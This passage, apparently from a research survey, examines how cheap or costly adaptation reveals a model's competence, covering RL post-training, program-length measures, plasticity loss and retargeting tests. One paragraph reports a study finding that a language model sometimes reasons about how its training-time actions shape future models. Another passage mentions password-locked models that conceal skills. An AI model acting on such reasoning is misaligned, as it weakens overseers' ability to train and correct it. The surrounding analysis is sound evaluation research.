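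A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get 23 per cent of problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64 per cent in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to problems that it got right less than 5 per cent of the time. At least one solution was valid for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for 5 of 6 problems from the 2024 AIME, leaving out one unclear case. The curves also crossed in programming, where a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

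Yue and colleagues also found that base models gave high probability to the trained models' solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k they plotted, so their method can detect an improvement that the base model doesn't achieve through repeated attempts.

Replies to Yue and colleagues have mostly disputed how far their result extends. One explanation for the result is that reinforcement learning gets no signal from problems the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that call for new reasoning, and counts a model's limits as having expanded if it begins to solve them with the same number of attempts. ProRL, a study of much longer training, reported such cases,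 according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL's results as mixed, with limits continuing to expand on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but not on others. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained at a larger scale would overtake the base model.

### Which choices produce the gain

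In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the solutions with the trained model running alongside it, and used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain from training.

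The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Making the base model begin with that word alone raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent, which was about a third of the gain from training. A word that is the same for every problem contains no information about how to solve any of them, so this part of the gain must come from skill the base model already had.

The rest is harder to assign. The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4 per cent is roughly 250 insertions per solution. A model that had read the problem chose each one, so together they could convey a good deal of mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the base model's own preferred tokens at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, accuracy reached only 14.7 per cent. Fixed rules for adding words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit either.

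Their results also count against the simplest version of the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model's already likely solutions more likely. They sampled from the base model in a way that strongly favours such solutions. On an easier set of problems, this sampling raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4. On the AIME, the sampling brought no consistent gain.

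Steering provides stronger evidence of hidden skill. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took the difference in internal activity between a small base model and its fully trained version. They converted it into a fixed pattern for a larger base model and added the pattern to that model's internal activity as it ran. The larger model's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions rose from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent, while its own fully trained version scored 67.8 per cent. A fixed pattern can't contain solutions to individual questions, so the larger base model must already have been able to solve many of the questions it had been getting wrong.

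*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the model's internal activity. It identifies 13 features, or recurring patterns, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end, and argues that training built them from scratch. But a pattern may also be absent because the model rarely writes the kind of text that activates it. Artificially activating the 13 patterns in the base model would help tell these explanations apart.

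### New skills from more reliable steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that making old skills more reliable can create a new one. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each step to 70 per cent, the model solves the whole problem about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), without having practised it as a whole.

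Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of algebra, so that models couldn't have memorised answers in pretraining. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by reinforcement learning on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. The trained models solved 22.6 per cent of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, succeeding in at least an eighth of attempts on each, with an average success rate of about 60 per cent. The success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps.

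Whether this counts as a new capability depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 0.24 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 73 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row, and Wang and colleagues would then class it as incapable. Yue and colleagues took up to 2,048 samples on the hardest AIME problems. With that many attempts, the same model would have a more than 99 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once, and they would then count it as capable.

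Allowing more attempts also gives the base model more help on every problem, because a checker has to pick out a correct solution. Picking one out of 128 takes up to 7 bits of information, and picking one out of 2,048 takes up to 11. A model that needs 11 bits of help each time is less capable, in any practical sense, than one that needs none.

Wang and colleagues also found that Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had done well before training, while Qwen models lost little. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it can lower a model's success on a few problems if success on others rises by more. This may partly explain why Yue and colleagues' trained models solved fewer problems than the base models when both had many attempts.

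The choice of task may also explain part of the disagreement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that conflicting results often reflect how well the base model already fits the task. Pretraining data contain a lot of school and contest mathematics, so reinforcement learning on those problems may mostly build on skills the model already has. In an invented algebra, even the single steps are unfamiliar, so some of the improvement on those steps may come from learning new skills.

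## How the adaptation method changes the result

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes two pretrained models and an untrained network on the same new task, and counts the examples that each one needs to reach two target scores:

| | Examples for 70% | Saving over the untrained network | Examples for 90% | Saving over the untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 400-fold | 5,000 | 8-fold |
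| Model B | 200 | 100-fold | 1,000 | 40-fold |
| Untrained network | 20,000 | | 40,000 | |

Model A seems more competent than model B if the target score is 70 per cent, but less competent if it is 90. This could happen if, for instance, A already knows how to lay out an answer but B knows more of the subject. Because their learning curves cross, anyone who reports results for only one target decides the ranking by choosing that target.

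Learning curves also cross in practice. Whitney and colleagues compared layers of ELMo, an early language model, as starting points for labelling words by part of speech. With 461 labelled examples, the lowest layer gave a shorter code for the labels than the middle layer (885 nats against 1,009), but with 474,838 examples, the middle layer's code was shorter (52,649 nats against 92,403).

They also construct an extreme case, in which the right answer depends on whether a hidden selection of the input's bits adds up to an odd number. One learner gets a hint that is right, for example, 90 per cent of the time, so it scores 90 per cent at once and never improves. Another gets the raw bits and does no better than chance until it has about as many examples as there are bits, when it can solve for the rule and answer perfectly. The first learner needs far fewer examples to reach a target of 85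 per cent, but only the second can reach 95 per cent.

The table is also based on a single adaptation method. Prompting the models, or tuning only some of their weights, would produce different curves in different units. Researchers need a common unit to compare prompts, training examples and changed weights.

### Program length as a common unit

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) convert all three into bits to clarify a dispute about the superficial alignment hypothesis, which comes from *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that the later training that turns it into an assistant mainly teaches it which format to use. If so, the later training mostly elicits skills, and a small set of examples should be enough. The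 *LIMA* team trained a model on 1,000 examples, with varied questions but answers in a consistent style, and it followed instructions well.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Performance kept improving with the number of examples, following a power law, rather than levelling off after a few.

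Model A in the opening example would give both sides something to cite, since it needs only 50 examples to score 70 per cent but 5,000 to score 90. The original hypothesis named no target score, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built one into their definition. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T.

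C(T, δ) is defined the same way, but for programs that can't use the model. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task. On this reading, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cut-off for a "short" program or a "high" score, so they plot program length against score.

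Each adaptation method produces a different kind of program. A prompting program contains a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and places before every test question. A data program contains compressed training examples. It unpacks one batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to unpack the next, as in prequential coding. An adapter program contains a small set of extra weights, usually stored at 16 bits each. The standard adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix that stays fixed. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the smallest LoRA adapter has 8,192 weights, compared with nearly 17 million in the matrix.

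The length of a program includes its script but not standard software libraries. Because the compression uses the model's own predictions, the same worked examples may add less length for a model that already knows the subject than for one that doesn't.

Every measurement is an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that works. If a 5,000-bit program works, a shorter one may too, and no general procedure can find the shortest. Program length also leaves out the effort of finding the program. If someone tests a million prompts and keeps the best, only the length of that prompt counts.

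### What the programs achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2 per cent. Most of those bits were probably overhead. A prompting script alone takes 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, the compressed prompt took up only about 650 bits.

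The first 4,358 bits raised Olmo3-32B's score by more than 40 points, but adding another 6 took roughly 275 times as many. With about 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical ImageNet photograph, the model reached 78.4 per cent, and even the largest programs did not do substantially better. This pattern fits both the *LIMA* result and the critics' objection.

In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase", the models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores.

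Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, training data among those of middle length, and adapter weights among the longest. Testing only prompts would therefore underestimate what a model can achieve with longer programs, while testing only adapters would overestimate the program length needed for a modest score.

Some of the bounds are probably very loose. SmolLM3 needed a program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits to reach its best GSM8K score. That is about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model, and the program apparently stored every tuned weight. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that the mathematics training set is about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should arrive at the same weights, so the true minimum is probably more than a thousand times lower. They tried a lower learning rate for tuning the whole model than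 for the data programs, which may be why no data program matched the score from whole-model tuning. The choice of learning rate may therefore have increased the measured program length more than a thousandfold.

They then compared pretrained models with versions that had also gone through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved scores further. Post-training also raised the best scores, for example from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent for SmolLM3 on GSM8K.

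However, the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included material for GSM8K and IFEval. Much of the adaptation had therefore happened before the measurement began, so the short programs don't show how easily these models would adapt to a task their developers had not prepared them for.

The from-scratch baseline is also missing, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not estimate how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model. They tried randomly initialised networks, but the best GSM8K score they got from an untrained Olmo3-7B was 1.1 per cent. Nobody can therefore calculate the ratio of the program lengths needed to reach 70 per cent with and without pretraining, though it must be very small.

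### Tuning only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis by restricting what tuning could change. They called knowledge superficial if a model could acquire it through changes to its output layer alone, the final matrix that converts the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained the output layers of Llama 2 base models to imitate the predictions of the corresponding chat models, leaving everything else fixed.

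On tests of toxic and unsafe answers, the new output layer did as well as full post-training. On GSM8K it did not:

| Model size | Base model (%) | New output layer (%) | Chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| 13 billion weights | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |

On average, the output layer recovered 58 per cent of the improvement in mathematics. In one example, the adapted model set out the cost of some pastries step by step, as the chat model did, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training is more than superficial, because reasoning also depends on deeper knowledge.

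Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried output-layer tuning on Olmo3-7B and found that the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate compared with the alternatives. Even in the smaller Llama 2 model, the output layer has about 131 million weights, or 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Yet it affects only the last step of the calculation, whereas a prompt of a few hundred words can influence every layer. Tuning only the output layer is therefore a poor way to find a small change that brings out a skill. It makes school mathematics seem to require new knowledge, even though program length suggests that a recent pretrained model needs very little more information to do it fairly well.

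Their reply doesn't prove that Llama 2 already had the missing skill. Even its chat versions were weak at GSM8K, and there may be no short program that would make the base models much better at it.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that tuning the whole network works better than training only the last layer when the test data resemble the training data, because full tuning can adapt the network's internal features. When the test data are very different, full tuning can do worse, because it distorts good features that last-layer training preserves. Training the last layer first and then the whole network gave better results on both kinds of data. Tuning only the last layer can therefore make a network look more or less capable, depending on how closely the test data resemble the training data.

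### Thirteen weights and ninety thousand attempts

The number of weights a network needs to change also depends on the training signal. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) added fixed random patterns to the weight matrices throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers, which control how much of each pattern to add. Reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, while training the model to imitate written solutions raised it only to 83. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 per cent and imitation reached 84.

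An experimenter who allowed only imitation would conclude that the model needed much larger changes than reinforcement learning requires. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a written solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is correct. Imitation training doesn't separate these from the details that matter, so the model is trained to reproduce all of them. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt, but all of that information concerns correctness.

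The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and took the untrained model's scores from another study. The same model's GSM8K score rose from 88.2 per cent before training to 91.8 with 13 trained numbers, a gain of less than 4 points instead of 15. Differences in prompts or scoring probably explain much of the gap between the two starting scores. If so, part of the larger gain may have come from learning to answer in the format required by the first test.

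Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each make 208 bits. To find them, Morris and colleagues made three passes through about 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, or about 90,000 attempts in a full run. They also tried several learning rates. Measured by its weights, the change therefore contains very little information, but finding it took a fairly large number of attempts. The number of attempts is the better measure of how soon a user could make the change.

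The effect of such small changes also depends on the model. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained weights as Llama models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, but differences in architecture could also contribute.

Prompting and fine-tuning can give different results even when both use the same examples. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested whether they could generalise from it. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, but fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relation they had learned if it belonged to a larger body of connected facts.

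Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, had found less difference between the methods. Earlier studies that favoured prompting had often prompted large models and fine-tuned small ones. When Mosbach and colleagues used the same models and number of examples for both methods, the two generalised about equally well to difficult test sets, though results varied widely. Neither study supports a general rule about which method reveals more of a model's competence. An experimenter who tests only one method may be measuring how well it suits the questions.

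### Networks that are harder to tune

Even with a fixed method, two networks may need different amounts of training for reasons other than skill. One reason is that some networks lose what they already know more easily when trained on something new. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-weight model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies trained on more text always did better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on several standard tests. On those tests it did no better than a copy trained on half as much text.

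To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models on different amounts of text and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first, the benefits of further pretraining outweigh the extra damage, but eventually the damage grows faster than the benefits and the fine-tuned model gets worse. A retargeting test based only on scores after fine-tuning would rank the longer-trained OLMo-1B as less competent, although it performed better before fine-tuning.

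Choosing a better learning rate solves only part of the problem. A lower rate does less damage but may be too low for the model to learn the new task well. For some tasks, the small models with very long pretraining did worse even when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each. They did not see the effect in OLMo models with 7 billion weights and up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, so it may appear only after much more pretraining in larger models.

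*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the damage to developers lowering the learning rate during pretraining. A network's sharpness measures how steeply its loss curves upwards when its weights move in the most sensitive direction. In the simplest case, where the loss forms a single valley with sharpness λ, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore keeps the sharpness below about 200, while 0.001 allows it to rise to 2,000. Lowering the rate lets the network settle into a narrower valley, and later fine-tuning can more easily push it out.

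Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown conclusively that this simple account holds for language models. But they found a related effect in four models with a billion weights each. When they fine-tuned copies of a model to the same loss on the new task, the copies trained at higher learning rates lost more of their general abilities. Two tuned models may therefore look equally good at the new task even though one has lost much more general ability than the other.

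A network may also lose plasticity, the ability to learn from further training. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in succession and found that this loss can be severe. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, continually resets selected parts of the network during ordinary training.

The same thing happens, more slowly, in language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its loss fell. They discarded each copy, so the main model never learned from the Vietnamese.

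Models with 5 and 12 million weights (excluding token embeddings) became slower at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million began to slow down only after the seventh. The largest, with 314 million, improved by more than 1.5 per cent before it began to decline. Larger models began to decline later, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size. Models that trained on all the languages mixed together also lost plasticity, so the loss doesn't require sudden changes of task.

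Vietnamese became harder to teach to these models, even though nobody had removed any Vietnamese from them. The models may have become worse at learning in general, or lost knowledge of other languages that had been helping. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured several changes inside the networks, such as growing weights and inactive units, but did not identify one decisive cause.

Comparing a model with an untrained network doesn't correct for lost plasticity, because the untrained network hasn't lost any. A model could know something useful about a new task and still learn it more slowly than the untrained network, giving a cost ratio above 1. One possible check is to reset the units that contribute almost nothing to the model's output, then repeat the test. Resetting them is very unlikely to add a skill, so if the model then learns much faster, lost plasticity probably slowed it before.

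It is sometimes harder to tell whether ease of tuning is separate from competence. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. They pretrained copies of an OLMo-2 model with a billion weights, then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning problems. Pretraining loss was 2.609 at the usual setting of 0.1 and worse at 0.3 (2.621) and 1.0 (2.706), but the models with the two higher settings did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

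Han and colleagues describe this as greater plasticity. They also found that stronger weight decay made it easier for a simple classifier to identify a text's topic and sentiment from the network's internal activity. A model with better-organised knowledge arguably has more of the skill to begin with, even if it predicts ordinary text slightly less well. In that case, easier adaptation would reflect a real difference in competence that the pretraining loss did not capture.

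### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Whitney and colleagues recommend that a benchmark specify the task and its data, the score that counts as success, and the learning algorithm. When models' curves cross, one target score isn't enough, and experimenters should report results at several. The target must also be achievable, so Whitney and colleagues suggest using the loss of a large network trained on the full raw dataset.

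The same settings may suit one model better than another, so fixing the algorithm isn't enough. But if experimenters pick a learning rate for each model by hand, the model that gets more attention has an advantage. A reasonable compromise is to try the same list of settings on every model, choose the best for each using separate validation data, and report how much compute the search used. Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning, and models pretrained with stronger weight decay still did better, which makes their result more convincing than a comparison at one setting.

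The list should include different adaptation methods as well as different settings. Changing only the fine-tuning procedure made a 12-point difference for the same pretrained URLB agents, and a language model's score can change with the wording of its prompt. The methods need to start from the same model and use the same examples, as in Mosbach and colleagues' study. Otherwise, a difference between methods may be due to the models or datasets.

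Some models may also have had more practice at the test than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives every model a round of reinforcement learning on the task before comparing scores, without using separate training data. Before this adaptation, models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. Afterwards, the two rankings agreed much more closely, which is consistent with some of the original differences having come from familiarity with a particular test. To measure how much adaptation each model needs, an experimenter could similarly train every model on the answer format first, using questions from an unrelated subject, and exclude that training from the measurement.

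Some test questions should resemble the training examples and some should differ from them, since whether last-layer or full tuning performs better can depend on the kind of question. A separate test of older abilities would show whether a model lost them in reaching its target, as overtrained models are prone to do.

The untrained network also needs the same treatment as the pretrained ones. Suppose the experimenter in the opening example had tuned the learning rate for models A and B but left the untrained network on the default. If a better rate would have let the untrained network reach 70 per cent with 5,000 examples instead of 20,000, the true savings would be 100-fold for A and 25-fold for B, a quarter of the reported figures.

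## What cheap or costly redirection shows about competence

If a system needs little data or compute to adapt to a new task, it probably had the skill already, and if it needs a great deal, it probably lacked the skill. Both inferences are more reliable for some tasks and adaptation methods than for others.

Suppose half of a large group of models have a certain skill. An experimenter adapts them all with the same small budget and notes which ones reach the target score. In this table, the success rates are invented, and the chances of prior skill follow from them:

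| Task and method | Skilled models that succeed (%) | Unskilled models that succeed (%) | Chance of prior skill after success (%) | Chance of prior skill after failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, good method | 90 | 5 | 95 | 10 |
| Easy task, good method | 90 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Hard task, weak method | 30 | 1 | 97 | 41 |

Before the test, each model had a 50 per cent chance of having the skill. Success on the easy task raises this only to 60 per cent, because many unskilled models succeed too. With the weak method, success is excellent evidence of prior skill, but failure is little evidence of its absence, because most skilled models also fail. Showing that a skill is absent therefore requires a powerful method. But powerful methods are also more likely to teach the skill, so success with one is weaker evidence that the model already had it.

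### When a low cost misleads

Comparing a system with an untrained network shows whether a task is easy to learn. It doesn't rule out every false positive, because a pretrained model has many advantages besides the skill in question. In Taylor and colleagues' games of noughts and crosses, a language model could win by copying the moves from one demonstration. An untrained network can't use the demonstration and would need far more data. The ratio of the data the pretrained model needs to the data the untrained network needs would be close to zero, even if the model had learned nothing about winning the game in pretraining.

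People differ in the same way. An adult who knows many card games may learn a new one in five minutes, while a small child may need months, but the adult couldn't play it beforehand either. The amount of training a learner needs depends on both what it already knows and how fast it learns. To separate the two, an experimenter would ideally use a third model with similar general training that is known to lack the skill. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length can help when a skill has many parts, but a simple new skill may look the same as one the model already had.

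Another check is to change the test so that the adaptation data no longer contain the answers. For example, a memorised game soon stops helping against an opponent that varies its moves. Greenblatt and colleagues' transfer from maths to coding is convincing because the maths data don't contain the answers to the coding problems.

### When a high cost misleads

When a skilled system fails at a task, the simplest explanation is that the method used to redirect it was weak. Some HILP agents, for example, could hardly navigate until Tu and colleagues computed the agents' task vectors differently. One failed method is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a skill. Several failures are stronger evidence if the methods have different weaknesses.

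Old habits can also make an agent harder to redirect. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in a maze. Each chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

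That agent can evidently find its way to a chest. If someone retrained it to ignore spare keys, much of the training might go into weakening its habit of going after keys. An experimenter could estimate how much by also retraining the agent to fetch a different object, one that the habit neither helps nor hinders.

An agent sometimes has a skill only as part of a habit. The CoinRun agent, for example, may jump only when it sees an obstacle on its right. It would then have to learn to jump left to fetch a coin from a ledge behind it. Whether it "can jump" depends on how broadly the experimenter defines jumping, and the need for extensive retraining is evidence that it lacks the broader skill.

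Barnes suggested that a model might also use knowledge in planning that no amount of tuning can make it state. Imagine a model that plans delivery routes and always avoids a certain road before it floods, but can't be trained to name the roads that are about to flood. It would fail completely at a task that required it to report its flood predictions, even though its routes depend on them. Doing arithmetic and writing down the result are likewise different tasks.

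Evaluators can look for such knowledge by setting tasks that require it but don't ask the model to state it. They then have to rule out other ways the model could have done the task. For example, the model might avoid the road only because lorries rarely used it in the training data. Evaluators who worry about what a model could do with its knowledge should give more weight to its plans than to what it reports knowing.

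A model might even take its own training into account. Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. Such reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that its researchers struggled to tell whether some models thought they were in training, because the models' reasoning was so elaborate late in one kind of reinforcement learning.

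### Success when the model tries

Philosophers have long suggested that people are able to do whatever they would do if they tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt this conditional analysis to language models. On their account, a model is able to do a task if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. The conditions include the prompt and how the experimenter samples words from the model's predictions. Harding and Sharadin call this directedness "trying", but they don't claim that models have intentions.

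A model that answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34 may be adding, or it may have been told to output 57 whatever the question, or to output a random number between 50 and 60. In the last two cases, its answer is right only by coincidence.

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test with two parts. The output should change when the experimenter changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. If the task is to add 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model that follows an instruction to output 57 fails the first part, and one that chooses at random between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second.

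The same kind of coincidence has affected real benchmarks. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples built so that those rules gave the wrong answer.

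To measure ability, an evaluator would ask many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the behavioural test, and score the rest. The evaluator would presumably discard Gopher's output "What's 6?" rather than count it as an addition error. However, the method could overstate the ability of a model that attempts only easy questions, so Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

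An output can pass the test and still be wrong. A model that answers every sum with a number one too high may be trying to add and making a consistent mistake, or it may be succeeding at a different task, adding two numbers and then adding one. Both explanations predict the same answers. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always settle which explanation is best. They suggest also examining the computations inside the model.

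For some tasks, the test can't be carried out. In translation, for example, any change to a sentence may affect how it should be translated, so the experimenter has no irrelevant changes to make.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis helps explain why different prompts work. They suggest that worked examples get a model to try the intended task, much as in Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account. Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes success more likely once the model is trying.

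### Evidence about the original model

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and weights. Changing the prompt therefore tests the same model under different conditions, but fine-tuning produces a different model. The tuned model's success is direct evidence only of what that model can do. But they accept success after very light fine-tuning as "indirect evidence" that the original model already had the ability. They also suggest that the computing power used in fine-tuning might measure how hard the ability was to bring out.

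The strength of this evidence depends on whether the change was too small to have supplied the skill. Harding and Sharadin suggest judging the amount of fine-tuning against the compute used in the original training. This has the same weakness as the Codex definition's limit on data. Shah and colleagues' comparison with learning from scratch avoids that weakness, but a model that learns a skill quickly can still appear to have had it already.

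On Harding and Sharadin's account, a password-locked model has its locked skills even if no evaluator knows the password, because the password is just another possible prompt. It is less clear how the account applies to Park and colleagues' image generators, which produced some combinations only when the experimenters changed the generators' internal activity. That change could count as either a special test condition or a change to the model. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention, and suggest treating whatever evaluators hold fixed in all their tests as part of the model.

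Suppose that no prompt brings out a skill but ten training examples do. The original model lacked the ability according to the conditional analysis, but it counts as capable under the Codex definition. Which definition is more useful depends on whether the people who might use the model can download its weights and train it, since they can't use the skill through prompts alone.

Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually leaves a model's harmful abilities intact but makes the model less likely to try to use them. One of their reasons is that a little further fine-tuning undoes the effect.

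A model that never tried to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt, would be harder to classify. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to call it able. Harding and Sharadin consider requiring that the model be likely to take some action that would typically produce the result. A retargeting test would instead measure how much training it took to restore the behaviour.

### The objectives still have to come from someone

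An experimenter can run a retargeting experiment without knowing the system's original goal. They can test the unchanged system on a new objective, confirm that it scores badly, and start retraining. This is an advantage over methods that begin by inferring a goal from behaviour.

But the experimenter still has to choose the new objectives. An evaluator with a particular concern, such as whether a model can break into computer networks, can test that skill and report how much adaptation the model needed. To make a claim about a system's competence in general, the evaluator must also decide how much each objective counts. In Eysenbach and colleagues' setting, a different weighting can reverse the ranking of two starting behaviours.

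Even when tasks are weighted equally, the type of average can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent has cost ratios of 0.01 and 1 on two tasks, while another has 0.2 on both. The ordinary average favours the second agent, with 0.2 against the first agent's 0.505. The geometric average, which is the square root of the two ratios multiplied together, favours the first agent, with 0.1 against 0.2. Reporting both ratios for each agent would be more informative.

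Measuring how hard an agent is to retarget does not require assuming that it had an original goal, but explaining the difficulty sometimes does. For example, anyone who argues that an agent learned slowly because it was attracted to keys must have noticed that attraction.

### Agents and Devices

Other yardsticks avoid retraining altogether. When Langosco and colleagues tested whether paths through a grid were goal-directed, they used a method called Agents and Devices, which compares two probabilities:

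p(path | agent) = Σ p(path | R) × prior(R), summed over candidate goals R

p(path | device) = Σ p(path | d) × prior(d), summed over arbitrary rules d

An agent mostly takes the best step towards its goal but sometimes moves at random. In Langosco and colleagues' 20-by-20 grid, a device saw only the kind of square it was facing and had a fixed response to each kind. They gave all the candidate goals equal prior probability, and did the same for all the devices.

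Each figure here is the negative logarithm of a probability, so a lower figure means a better fit. For paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, the figures were 14.1 for an agent and 30 for a device. For paths that mostly wandered, they were 72 for an agent and 69 for a device, so the device fitted slightly better.

This method measures how well a system's behaviour serves some goal on the list, but not whether the system could pursue a different one. A maze-runner that follows stored routes and one that uses a map could therefore look equally like agents, and only a retargeting test would distinguish them.

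The two methods could also give different results for an agent that explores without a task. Its path might fit no single goal square, so Agents and Devices could well classify it as a device even if it would learn to reach any square on the grid with a little training. But the method needs only recorded behaviour, so it can be used on a system that nobody can retrain.

### Perplexity

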